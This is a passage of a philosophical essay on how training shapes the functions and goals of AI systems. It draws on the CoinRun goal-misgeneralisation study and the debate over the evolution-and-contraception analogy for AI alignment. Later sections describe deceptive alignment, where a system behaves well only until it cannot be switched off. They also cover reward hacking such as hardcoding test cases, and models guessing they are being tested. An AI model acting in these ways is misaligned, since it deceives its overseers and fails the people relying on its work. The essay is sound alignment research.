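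When a language model is trained by rewarding its whole replies, its outputs seem to affect the situation it faces next if each word counts as an output. Every word the model writes becomes part of its input, so a well-chosen opening can earn reward by making a good ending possible. But if the whole reply counts as a single output, the model is more like a gambler learning which of several slot machines pays best. Butlin denies that systems trained only on such problems are generally agents, because their choices don't change the situation they face next. Likewise, if the prompts come from a fixed list, the model's reply to one prompt doesn't affect the next. Butlin treats whole sentences as the outputs of some translation systems, so he can't assume that the word is always the right unit.

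The difficulty disappears when training involves several rounds of interaction. Suppose a model writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again, and earns reward only if the final version works. Each attempt then affects what the model sees next. In a later post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that language models are increasingly embedded in systems that use tools. On Butlin's view, using tools makes a model an agent only if its training was sensitive to the results.

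A model trained with both pretraining and reinforcement learning may be an agent in only some of what it does. Butlin holds that systems become agents gradually, as the right kind of learning explains more of their outputs. A model's ability to spell French words probably comes from pretraining, while its habit of testing a program before declaring it finished might come from reinforcement learning.

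However, a goal in Butlin's sense is a standard that comes from a system's history, and he says he isn't describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. Some methods of reinforcement learning don't require the system to represent which situations its actions will lead to. So a network can have greater reward as its goal in this sense without containing any representation of reward that guides its choices the way the woman's wish to stay childless guides hers. To show that a network has a goal that guides its choices in that way, we would need evidence about how it works inside or how it behaves when conditions change.

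### The makers' purposes

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine that a bank refuses Lucie a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a credit score of 550. Lucie asks what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The network started out as a general program, and with different training data it could have learned to predict people's favourite films. It became a credit scorer because programmers trained it on millions of old cases, giving it a lower error score when its answer was close to a human assessor's. Cappelen and Dever start from this causal history to explain what the network's outputs mean. They also propose that teleological functions explain how such a system can ascribe a property to a person.

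But the training and the bank's purpose can conflict. The bank wants to know who will repay, whereas training kept whatever matched the human assessors. If the assessors had been unfair to people from Lucie's district, SmartCredit would have learned to be unfair to them too. If it then gave Lucie 550 although she would have repaid in full, it would be doing what its training favoured but not what the bank bought it to do.

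*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a conference abstract, argues that human intentions are a better basis than training history for saying what a network's states represent. On this account, an AI system has a "deployment function" if people design, deploy or use it to do something. A chatbot deployed to answer factual questions is for answering them, even if its training only taught it to predict text. Each component's function is its contribution to the system's task.

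Hurshman (2024) objected that engineers can't give functions to components they know nothing about. The abstract gives the counterexample of ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. The minerals helped by forming the plates, so that was their function.

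The abstract also argues that deployment functions suit researchers who study the insides of networks, because they usually want to know how components help with the tasks people now use a model for. This is a good argument when the aim is to repair or improve a model. But the abstract says researchers also want to predict failures, and training history may be a better guide to those. Someone who assumed that SmartCredit identified people who would repay, because the bank wanted it to, would not think to check the old assessments for unfairness.

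The definition also seems to let any use confer a function. If a fraudster uses a chatbot to write convincing lies, then writing them becomes one of its functions, and the components that make it refuse are apparently malfunctioning. But we wouldn't call a kitchen knife defective because it was too blunt for its owner to commit murder with. The account could give developers' purposes priority over users', or accept that a system can have conflicting functions. In any case, an artefact can plausibly have one function from its makers and another from its training, just as an eyelid can be subject to both a reflex and an intention.

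### The CoinRun agent

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately produced a conflict of this kind. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past pits and enemies. During training, a coin was always at the right-hand end. Touching it ended the level and earned 10 points, the only reward available. The trained agent played well, even on levels it had never seen.

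The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often went straight past the coin to the right-hand end. They called this goal misgeneralisation, which happens when an agent in new conditions competently pursues something that only coincided with the training objective during training.

"Get the coin" and "go right" both fit the agent's training history. In every level, an agent following either rule would have earned the same 10 points, so we can't tell from the record of its moves and rewards which one it learned.

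The reason for the rewards does not by itself settle what the network is for, because training can strengthen only responses that a network already has, at least slightly. The game gave points for touching the coin, not for reaching the end of the level, just as frogs benefited from food and not from small dark things as such. This suggests that training favoured the agent's behaviour because it got the coin. But if nothing inside the network distinguished a coin from the background, training could not have retained anything because it tracked coins. The kimu raised the same problem, since they responded to red but benefited from escaping the snorf.

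The history also contains another chain of effects, in which going right led to touching the coin, which earned reward. Papineau's test is to find which result a creature would pursue even if it didn't believe that the result led to anything else. This agent probably had no beliefs about what led to what, but moving the coin is a rough substitute for changing such beliefs. The agent kept going right when this no longer got it the coin, which suggests that "going right" describes what it learned to do better than "getting the coin" does.

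If the agent wanted the coin and mistakenly expected to find it at the end of the level, it should still have taken a coin that it met on the way. The mistaken expectation therefore explains its behaviour only if the agent couldn't recognise a coin anywhere else.

The agent was not malfunctioning by the standards of its training. If its function was to go right, it did so. If its function was to get the coin, it failed because its surroundings had changed, as the glow-worm fails to find a mate near street lamps. That failure would be a mismatch, because the same agent would have reached the coin if the researchers had put it back at the end. A malfunction would be something like a damaged memory chip altering the agent's weights so that it fell into every pit.

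The deployment account could lead to a different verdict. If somebody uses the agent to collect coins, a component that steers it past them fails to contribute to that task and so counts as malfunctioning, although nothing inside the agent changed when the coin moved. But Langosco and colleagues wanted to show that an agent could keep its skills while pursuing the wrong thing, so for their purposes the agent worked very well when it ran past the coin.

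An engineer who wants the agent to collect coins can reduce the failure whichever verdict is right. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in even a small proportion of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often. Going right no longer always earned the reward, so training could favour going to the coin instead.

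## What does the human case show about whether AI will pursue its training objective?

The CoinRun agent is a small network that can do little except run and jump. People who worry about far more capable systems often argue from the example of humans. Selection favoured our ancestors for leaving descendants, but humans later invented the contraceptive pill.

### The argument from evolution

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a system's purpose, which is what something else optimised it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimises for. The paper counts a system as optimising only if it searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap's purpose is to keep water in a bottle, but it has no goal because it does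 no such search. Image classifiers generally don't either, but a neural network could learn to.

If a trained network compared its plans against an objective, there would be two objectives involved. Programmers write the training objective. Training would find the network's own objective, which nobody writes, by settling on one that works well in the training environment. After training, the network's behavior would depend on its own objective.

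Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an example from outside computing. To a first approximation, selection favours organisms for their inclusive fitness, and it produced human brains that make plans. But people don't usually care how common their genes are, so their plans can turn out very badly by that measure, as a decision not to have children might.

We can set out the argument that people draw from this as follows:

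1. Selection favoured human traits for their contribution to inclusive fitness.
2. Capable humans knowingly pursue other things at the expense of their inclusive fitness.
3. Training resembles selection in the respect that matters.
4. So a capable AI system will, by default, pursue something other than its training objective.

Soares (So8res) adds that any mismatch between an AI's goals and ours is likely to grow once the AI leaves its training conditions and starts optimising in earnest, because two similar standards can have very different best outcomes. Somebody who likes warmth and somebody who likes sunshine might agree about every town in Britain, but if they could live anywhere, one might choose a cloudy rainforest and the other a cold, bright plateau. Eliezer Yudkowsky emphasises the speed of technological change. In his view, farming did not immediately separate human behaviour from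 fitness, but contraception came with a burst of other technology, much too fast for selection to respond. He and Soares also wrote a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

Hubinger and colleagues make a weaker claim. In a footnote, they call the comparison an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, and they don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny. An existence proof shows only that something can happen, and a single species could hardly establish the conclusion above, that it will happen by default.

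The argument also leaves aside whether the training objective is good. If raters reward a chatbot for confident mistakes, it may cause trouble by pursuing what its training rewarded. Hubinger and colleagues use "outer alignment problem" for the gap between the designers' intentions and the training objective, and "inner alignment problem" for the gap between the training objective and the network's own objective. Contraception is supposed to be evidence about the inner problem.

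### Was fitness the target of selection?

In *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, Sotala denies that selection optimised humans for inclusive fitness. He argues that evolution selects for traits, and that fitness measures how strongly it favours each one.

His example is a breeder who has 100 moths and wants paler ones. A single gene with a pale version and a dark version affects their colour. Thirty-six moths have two copies of the pale version, 48 have one copy of each, and 16 have two copies of the dark version. The breeder breeds from all the palest moths, three quarters of the mixed ones and half of the darkest. If each chosen moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, the original 120 copies of the pale version produce 5,400 new copies, an average of 45 each. The original 80 copies of the dark version produce 2,600, an average of 32.5 each.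 These averages are the two versions' fitnesses. The pale version's share has risen from 60% to 67.5%.

If you select moths for pale wings, their fitnesses measure how strongly you favour pale wings. It would be odd to say that you were selecting for fitness, since any trait you selected for would have the highest fitness. Sotala thinks the same is true when birds do the selecting by eating the moths they can see.

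Sotala adds that what natural selection favours keeps changing. Some bacteria make a poison along with its antidote, and spread by killing their neighbours. Once only immune bacteria remain, making the poison wastes energy, so selection favours those that stop. Later it favours those that stop making the antidote too, which makes the poison useful again. By contrast, engineers who train a network to classify pictures reward the same thing throughout. He therefore expects AI systems to be much more likely than humans to do what their training selected them for.

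In the comments, leogao replied that the breeder differs from the birds because the breeder decides on pale wings and the fitnesses follow from that decision, whereas nobody decided that moths in sooty towns should be dark. Dark moths spread there because they survived and reproduced, so it makes more sense to say that selection favours survival and reproduction than that it favours any colour. Leogao also argued that changing conditions are common in reinforcement learning. When a program such as AlphaGo learns the board game Go, training might favour some tactic while its opponents are weak, and stop favouring it once they learn to defend against it. Sotala answered that AlphaGo is always rewarded for winning. He thought the bacteria were more like a program that is rewarded for winning until it wins consistently, and is then rewarded for losing.

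The 2026 essay *the evolution argument sucks* makes a related complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which it cites as an example of the claim that genes have the "goal" of making as many copies as possible of a particular molecule. If selection favoured that, animals could do very well by packing extra copies of their DNA into every cell, which would take almost no resources. Animals don't do this because selection favours the spread of heritable traits, and the extra molecules would not produce any more animals.

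Sotala is right that fitness isn't what each trait is for, but lowering the loss isn't what each part of a network is for either. If we shouldn't say that selection aimed people at fitness, we also shouldn't say that training aims networks at a low loss, so this objection doesn't make the two processes any less similar. A constant reward also doesn't ensure that a network learns to pursue what is rewarded. The CoinRun agent was rewarded for reaching the coin throughout training, but it learned to move to the right instead.

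### Have people stopped wanting what selection favoured?

Sotala also thinks contraception is a poor example of people turning away from what selection favoured. Sexual desire alone was never enough, since a baby dies unless somebody looks after it, and parents had ways to limit their families long before the pill. The usual story, in which sexual desire led to children until contraception separated the two, leaves this out. Sotala quotes *The Anthropology of Childhood*, which reports that the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, disposed of about one child in five, and that 54 of 141 births in a study of the Ayoreo in Bolivia ended in infanticide. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, generally have smaller families than farmers, for whom children are useful workers.

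Sotala concludes that selection gave people many desires, including desires for sex and for children, and a complicated way of weighing them. A childless couple is weighing the same sorts of things as their ancestors did, in different conditions. Most people still want children. In a 2022 study he cites, 22% of people neither had children nor wanted any. So if selecting humans to care about their offspring is like training an AI to care about human values, he thinks the human case is mildly encouraging.

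Leogao accepted that people still have roughly the desires that selection favoured, but said this had always been consistent with the argument from evolution, which is that the same desires now have different results. This seems right. A forager who could carry only one small child might have had more surviving children by limiting births. In the Uppsala cohort, most people had small families, even though those with the most children left the most descendants.

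Sotala's encouraging comparison also assumes that training would reinforce caring about human values. But training reinforces whatever produced the outputs that scored well, which could be caring about people or caring about their approval. We would have to know what the network had learned before we could say which of these resembles the parents' concern for their offspring.

A different defence is that humans have been very successful in evolutionary terms. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that if intelligence commonly made species lose interest in reproducing, we might find the ruins of cities built by intelligent dinosaurs or elephants that had died out. We find no such ruins, and there are now about eight billion people. The "sharp left turn" in the title is a hypothetical point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour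 fails to keep up.

However, a large population doesn't show that people pursue fitness, just as the CoinRun agent's high scores during training didn't show that it wanted coins. People who cared only about comfort and company would have reason to invent sewers and vaccines, and their population would grow as a result. Selection also depends on how well one version of a gene does compared with other versions, and doubling everybody's descendants leaves that comparison unchanged. The missing ruins are weak evidence too, since we know of only one species that has built cities.

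The 2026 essay goes further and suggests that a stronger urge to reproduce might have left fewer people alive today, because people with a weaker urge had time to build industrial civilisation. A commenter doubted that anybody could measure this, and the author agreed that it was the essay's most speculative argument. In the commenter's summary, humans are far better than chance at producing babies but far worse than they could be. This offers little comfort about AI safety, because the comparison counted only population size, and a population of eight billion could include a great many people whose lives went badly.

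### Two levels of learning

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, accepts that people don't pursue inclusive fitness, but argues that the reason doesn't apply to AI. Selection can change only genes, which set up a learning brain and its reward signals, and people acquire their values through that learning. Those values are lost at death, except for what the person has passed on through culture. Pope estimates that a brain updating itself only twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection takes one step. Engineers usually train AI systems differently, using gradient descent to change the same network that will later act.

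Pope had made the same objection in the comments on Soares's post, where he added that our ancestors had no concept of inclusive fitness. A genetic change that disposed people to value whatever fitted that concept could not have helped anybody who lacked the concept. So it would be an enormous coincidence if the rewards that taught people to value food and family also taught them to value inclusive fitness once biologists had described it. He compared this to getting a plane to a particular airport when you don't know where the airport is and can only change the shape of the plane's body before take-off. But an AI system will presumably have a concept of human values while it is still being trained.

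He also denies that modern people are like a trained system in new surroundings. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin but kept the agent's weights. The human equivalent would be moving one of our ancestors into a modern town. The woman on the pill did all her learning in the modern world, so she is more like a second network with the same design as the first but trained on different data.

Women who were already adults when the pill went on sale in 1960 are a closer parallel to the CoinRun test. They had learned what they wanted in a world without the pill, and many soon began to take it. Their example shows that wants can outlast the conditions in which people formed them. It doesn't show why these women didn't want inclusive fitness, but Pope already offers an explanation for that.

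### Is gradient descent any less blind?

James Payor replied to Pope that gradient descent makes whatever small changes to the weights improve the results and, like evolution, takes no account of how the network gets those results. It doesn't act on a separate part of the network that contains its values. He therefore expected training to build up a tangle that further training would not neatly reorganise. As possible evidence, he mentioned that it seems hard to retrain a finished language model to fill in missing text in the middle of a passage, although a model can easily learn this if trained on it from the start. He also thought that our ancestors did have ideas close to fitness, such as the number of their descendants or the power of their family, and that he valued some of these things himself.

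Pope answered that the two levels of learning mattered, not whether either process was blind or inefficient. People tend to value things their ancestors had concepts of, such as family, more than they value inclusive fitness, as he would expect. He added that a person's inclusive fitness becomes apparent only over a very long time, so it could rarely reward anything the person had learned.

Pope's argument explains very well why people don't pursue inclusive fitness specifically. The human case would tell us almost nothing about AI if a system's goal could differ from the standard that shaped it only when there were two levels. But CoinRun had no second level. Gradient descent acted directly on the agent's weights, and the agent still learned to pursue something that only coincided with its reward. Payor is therefore right that acting directly on a network is not the same as choosing its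 goal. In the taxi example, the slope of the loss gave the direction to move the weight, but no information about why a fare might depend on distance.

Pope compares evolution to a car company run by insane clowns, who use landmines as hubcaps, and argues that other manufacturers can learn nothing when its cars explode. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that being able to explain one case fully is no reason to ignore it, and that by this standard we would have to give up most arguments from similar cases. Other manufacturers can learn nothing from the landmines, but if some of the cars exploded because of leaking petrol, they should check their own fuel tanks. Evolution's two-level process is like the landmines, while selection by results is more like the petrol, because gradient descent uses it too.

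The 2026 essay reaches much the same conclusion as Pope with a different argument. It argues that no set of genes could reliably make an adult want something as abstract as genetic fitness in every environment the adult might grow up in. The nearest equivalent for AI would be trying to give a network a goal by choosing only its architecture and training settings, which nobody proposes to do. Evolution's failure is therefore weak evidence that people who can adjust the network itself will also fail.

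Pope and one of the essay's commenters prefer to compare AI training with the learning that happens within a human life. A person's reward signals then correspond to the training objective, and the values the person learns correspond to the network's goals. This comparison avoids the problem of the two levels, but it gives little reason to expect a network to pursue reward. A child who enjoys her grandmother's cooking may come to love her grandmother, and would not trade her grandmother for an injection that activated the same reward signals.

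### What a record of rewards leaves open

Hubinger and colleagues give an imaginary example that doesn't involve evolution. An agent learns to find its way through mazes and earns 1 point for reaching a door. Every door in training happens to be red. We can compare two objectives that the agent might have learned:

- *Door*: 1 for reaching a door, 0 otherwise.
- *Red*: 1 for reaching something red, 0 otherwise.

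As with getting the coin and going right, the rewards fit both objectives. If the researchers then build a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent with the *Door* objective will find the door, while one with the *Red* objective will go just as skilfully to a chair.

The AI researcher Alex Turner raised the same problem about inclusive fitness in a comment on Soares's post. Soares had asked whether parents would mind if their child moved into a computer and no longer had any genes. Turner pointed out that our ancestors' history fits "spread your genes" and "spread the patterns of information that make you up" equally well, because none of them ever had to choose between the two. So it isn't clear that parents who were happy with the move would be departing from what selection favoured. Another commenter, David Johnston, suggested asking what a computer scientist who had designed evolution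 would have wanted to achieve, but suspected that this begs the question.

A training objective is a formula that somebody wrote down, and we can ask that person what they meant by it. In the maze example, the formula mentions doors but not colour. But it can affect the weights only through the rewards the agent receives, and in every maze the agent meets in training, a formula about red things would have given the same rewards.

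A commenter on the 2026 essay argued that evolution only illustrates the real argument, which is that we can adjust a very complicated system until it achieves a low loss without learning how it does so. We therefore can't be confident about what the system will do in new conditions unless we study it further. This argument does not rely on inclusive fitness, and Pope's objections to the comparison with evolution do not refute it.

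But its conclusion is weaker than the one people draw from contraception. If the record of rewards fits both objectives, it gives no reason to think the agent has learned the wrong one. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about this dispute, a character called Simplicia complains that her opponent won't accept "We train for X and get X" as a step in any plan, although engineers often succeed in training networks for very specific tasks. She is right about tasks that resemble the training, and more varied training widens the range of such tasks, as it did for the CoinRun agent. But nobody can include every future situation in the training, and designers may not think of the one that matters.

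In his exchange with leogao, Sotala came to distinguish a weak and a strong version of the argument from evolution. The weak version says that a goal keeps working in the same way whatever the process that created it was selecting for, so we have no particular reason to expect an AI to keep producing the intended results once conditions have changed enough. The strong version says that the human case gives us good reason to expect an AI's behaviour to depart from the intended goal until it is practically unrecognisable. Sotala accepts the weak version and rejects the strong one, and the 2026 essay likewise accepts only that such a departure is possible. The evidence supports this position. People who use contraception show that a capable planner need not aim at what its ancestors were selected for, but their example can't show how often this will happen in systems that learn differently,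 or how far those systems will depart from what their designers intended.

### Does it matter whether anything is malfunctioning?

The argument needs only a premise about behaviour, that capable people knowingly pursue other things at the expense of their inclusive fitness. This is true of the childless couple whether or not any part of them is malfunctioning. If biologists discovered a mechanism for wanting children and found that it was broken in the woman, she would still be a capable planner who didn't aim at fitness. The same would be true if they found nothing wrong with her. So the argument can't be answered by saying that people who use contraception are defective, or that they are perfectly healthy.

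Whether the couple's decision came from a fault affects what we should expect from AI and where engineers should look for problems. The couple who use condoms seem to have no faulty parts, and their ability to plan is working well when it prevents a birth. A trained network could likewise pursue the wrong thing with every part working as training shaped it. Every copy with the same weights would then share the problem, and a test of the network's skills might not reveal it. Making the network a better planner would not help either, just as a more reliable memory makes a woman on the pill less likely to miss one, and so less likely to conceive. Faults, by contrast, tend to be irregular, so a fault might affect only some copies of a system, and engineers could hope to find it by looking for damage.

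Knowing what a network is for doesn't tell us what it will pursue, just as knowing what ovaries are for doesn't tell us whether a woman wants a baby. Even if the function of a chatbot is to give accurate answers, it doesn't follow that the chatbot will try to give them.

We also can't infer a system's function, or whether it is malfunctioning, from what it pursues. If a chatbot turned out to be pursuing its users' approval, its function could still be to give accurate answers, and it might not be malfunctioning. A company that had sold it as a source of accurate answers would have good reason to withdraw it whether or not it was malfunctioning.

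### Goals close to what training rewarded

For prediction, the content of desires matters more than whether anything is malfunctioning. On Papineau's view, desires are for results more immediate than spreading genes, such as food or sex, which used to contribute to fitness. If AI training works similarly, we should expect a network's goals to be closely connected to whatever earned reward, as going right was to getting the coin. On the cruder view that every evolved desire is a desire to spread genes, people on the pill constantly fail to get what they want, and we can learn little from the human case about which goals training will produce.

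Some people expect something much stranger, such as an AI that wants to fill the universe with tiny metal squiggles. Leogao described how training might produce one. Suppose a system wants squiggles from early on, and understands that people will switch it off if it makes them unhappy. It will then make them happy, and training will reward it for doing so. Once people could no longer switch it off, it would start making squiggles. Almost any goal could survive training this way, since it would give a clever system the same reason to behave well. Hubinger and colleagues call such a system deceptively aligned, because it pursues the training objective only as a means to something else.

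Contraception is not an example of deceptive alignment. Our ancestors could not have been having babies just to get past selection while really wanting a childless life, because they didn't know selection was happening. For the same reason, the human case is not good evidence *against* deceptive alignment. Until very recently no creature understood the process that was shaping it, so the human case doesn't show what happens when a system does.

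That possibility aside, it is somewhat reassuring that goals should lie close to what training rewarded. A chatbot whose raters preferred kind and accurate answers is much more likely to end up caring about kindness, accuracy or approval than about squiggles. Turner also observed that humans did acquire human values, so at least one kind of learning system must be able to acquire them without extraordinary luck. He questioned Soares's claim that small mismatches become large ones when a system optimises strongly. He imagined a copy of himself that differed only in valuing coffee enough to spend $40 a month on it, and doubted that the two would become seriously opposed if both became much more powerful.

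The coffee drinker has all of Turner's other values and one extra. A system that had one value *in place of* another would be different. Consider a medical chatbot whose goal is for patients to feel reassured rather than to be well. This goal is close to good medicine in that the two coincide in nearly every training example, because good advice is usually reassuring. But a patient with an early cancer might feel most reassured if nobody told her about it, and for her the chatbot's goal could be fatal. Sex was likewise closely tied to reproduction for our ancestors, but with contraception it can produce no children at all. How much comfort we should take from a system's goal being close to the one we wanted therefore depends on which cases separate the two, and on how much is at stake in them.

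### What do current systems seem to pursue?

*the evolution argument sucks* recommends giving up the analogy and looking at AI systems themselves. Someone estimating the casualties in a particular war would not rely on the average for all wars once they had evidence about the armies involved. The author suggests that a broad comparison with evolution may have been a reasonable part of a best guess in 2005, but researchers can now observe how trained networks behave on inputs unlike their training data. The author also expected in 2015 that any AI capable of intelligent behaviour would have obvious goals, as intelligent animals do, but changed that view when language models learned to hold conversations without seeming to pursue much. This is good evidence that conversation doesn't require goals of that kind. It is less informative about models trained to finish long tasks, where planning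 ahead is more useful.

The behaviour of such models suggests a goal that contraception would not have led us to predict. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current systems routinely take unintended actions to score well. Some train on the questions they will later be tested on, or play down problems in their work. Others "hardcode" test cases. For example, a user asks a model for a program that sorts any list of names, and supplies three lists to test it. The model writes a program that recognises those three lists and prints the correct answers, but can't sort any others.

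Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks this behaviour is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles what it calls fitness-seeking, a family of motivations that centre on doing well in training and evaluations. Wanting reward is one of them. Redwood's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that training could plausibly produce such motivations because they are simple and lead to high scores without unnecessary reasoning. A model that wants squiggles has to work out that pleasing people will help it make squiggles later, whereas a model that wants a high score can pursue one directly.

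A model that wanted reward for its own sake would be like a person who wanted inclusive fitness for its own sake. It would pursue its training objective, so the conclusion of the argument from evolution would be false for that model. Pope's point about concepts helps explain why this could happen to a language model although it didn't happen to us. Our ancestors had no concept of inclusive fitness, but a language model's training text includes a great deal about tests, scores and how people train models, so training can reinforce plans that refer to those things. Pope gives the concepts an AI will have as a reason for optimism because they will include human values, but they will also include the concept of a score.

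If the conclusion were false in this way, that would not be reassuring. The person who asked for the sorting program wanted to sort names, and a model that aims only at its score will help with that only as far as the tests require. Redwood Research thinks fitness-seeking could lead to people losing control of AI, but acknowledges that its analysis is speculative.

Hardcoding doesn't by itself show that a model wants a high score. The model might want to please the person who asked, and treat passing the tests as a sign of success. It might also have no goal in the relevant sense, only a habit that training strengthened because it often worked. These possibilities correspond to the *Door* and *Red* objectives, and researchers can distinguish them in the same way, by separating conditions that used to occur together. They could tell the model that nobody will score the program but somebody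 will use it tomorrow to sort 5,000 names. A model that wanted to help would write a program that sorts. One that wanted a high score would have no reason to prefer a working program to a hardcoded one, and one with only a habit might still print the three answers.

This is Papineau's test for desires, but it is harder to apply to a model than to the woman on the pill. She has no reason to pretend that she wants to avoid a pregnancy, and a researcher could observe her for thirty years. A model that aimed at a high score might write the better program because it judged that the story about the 5,000 names could be a test.
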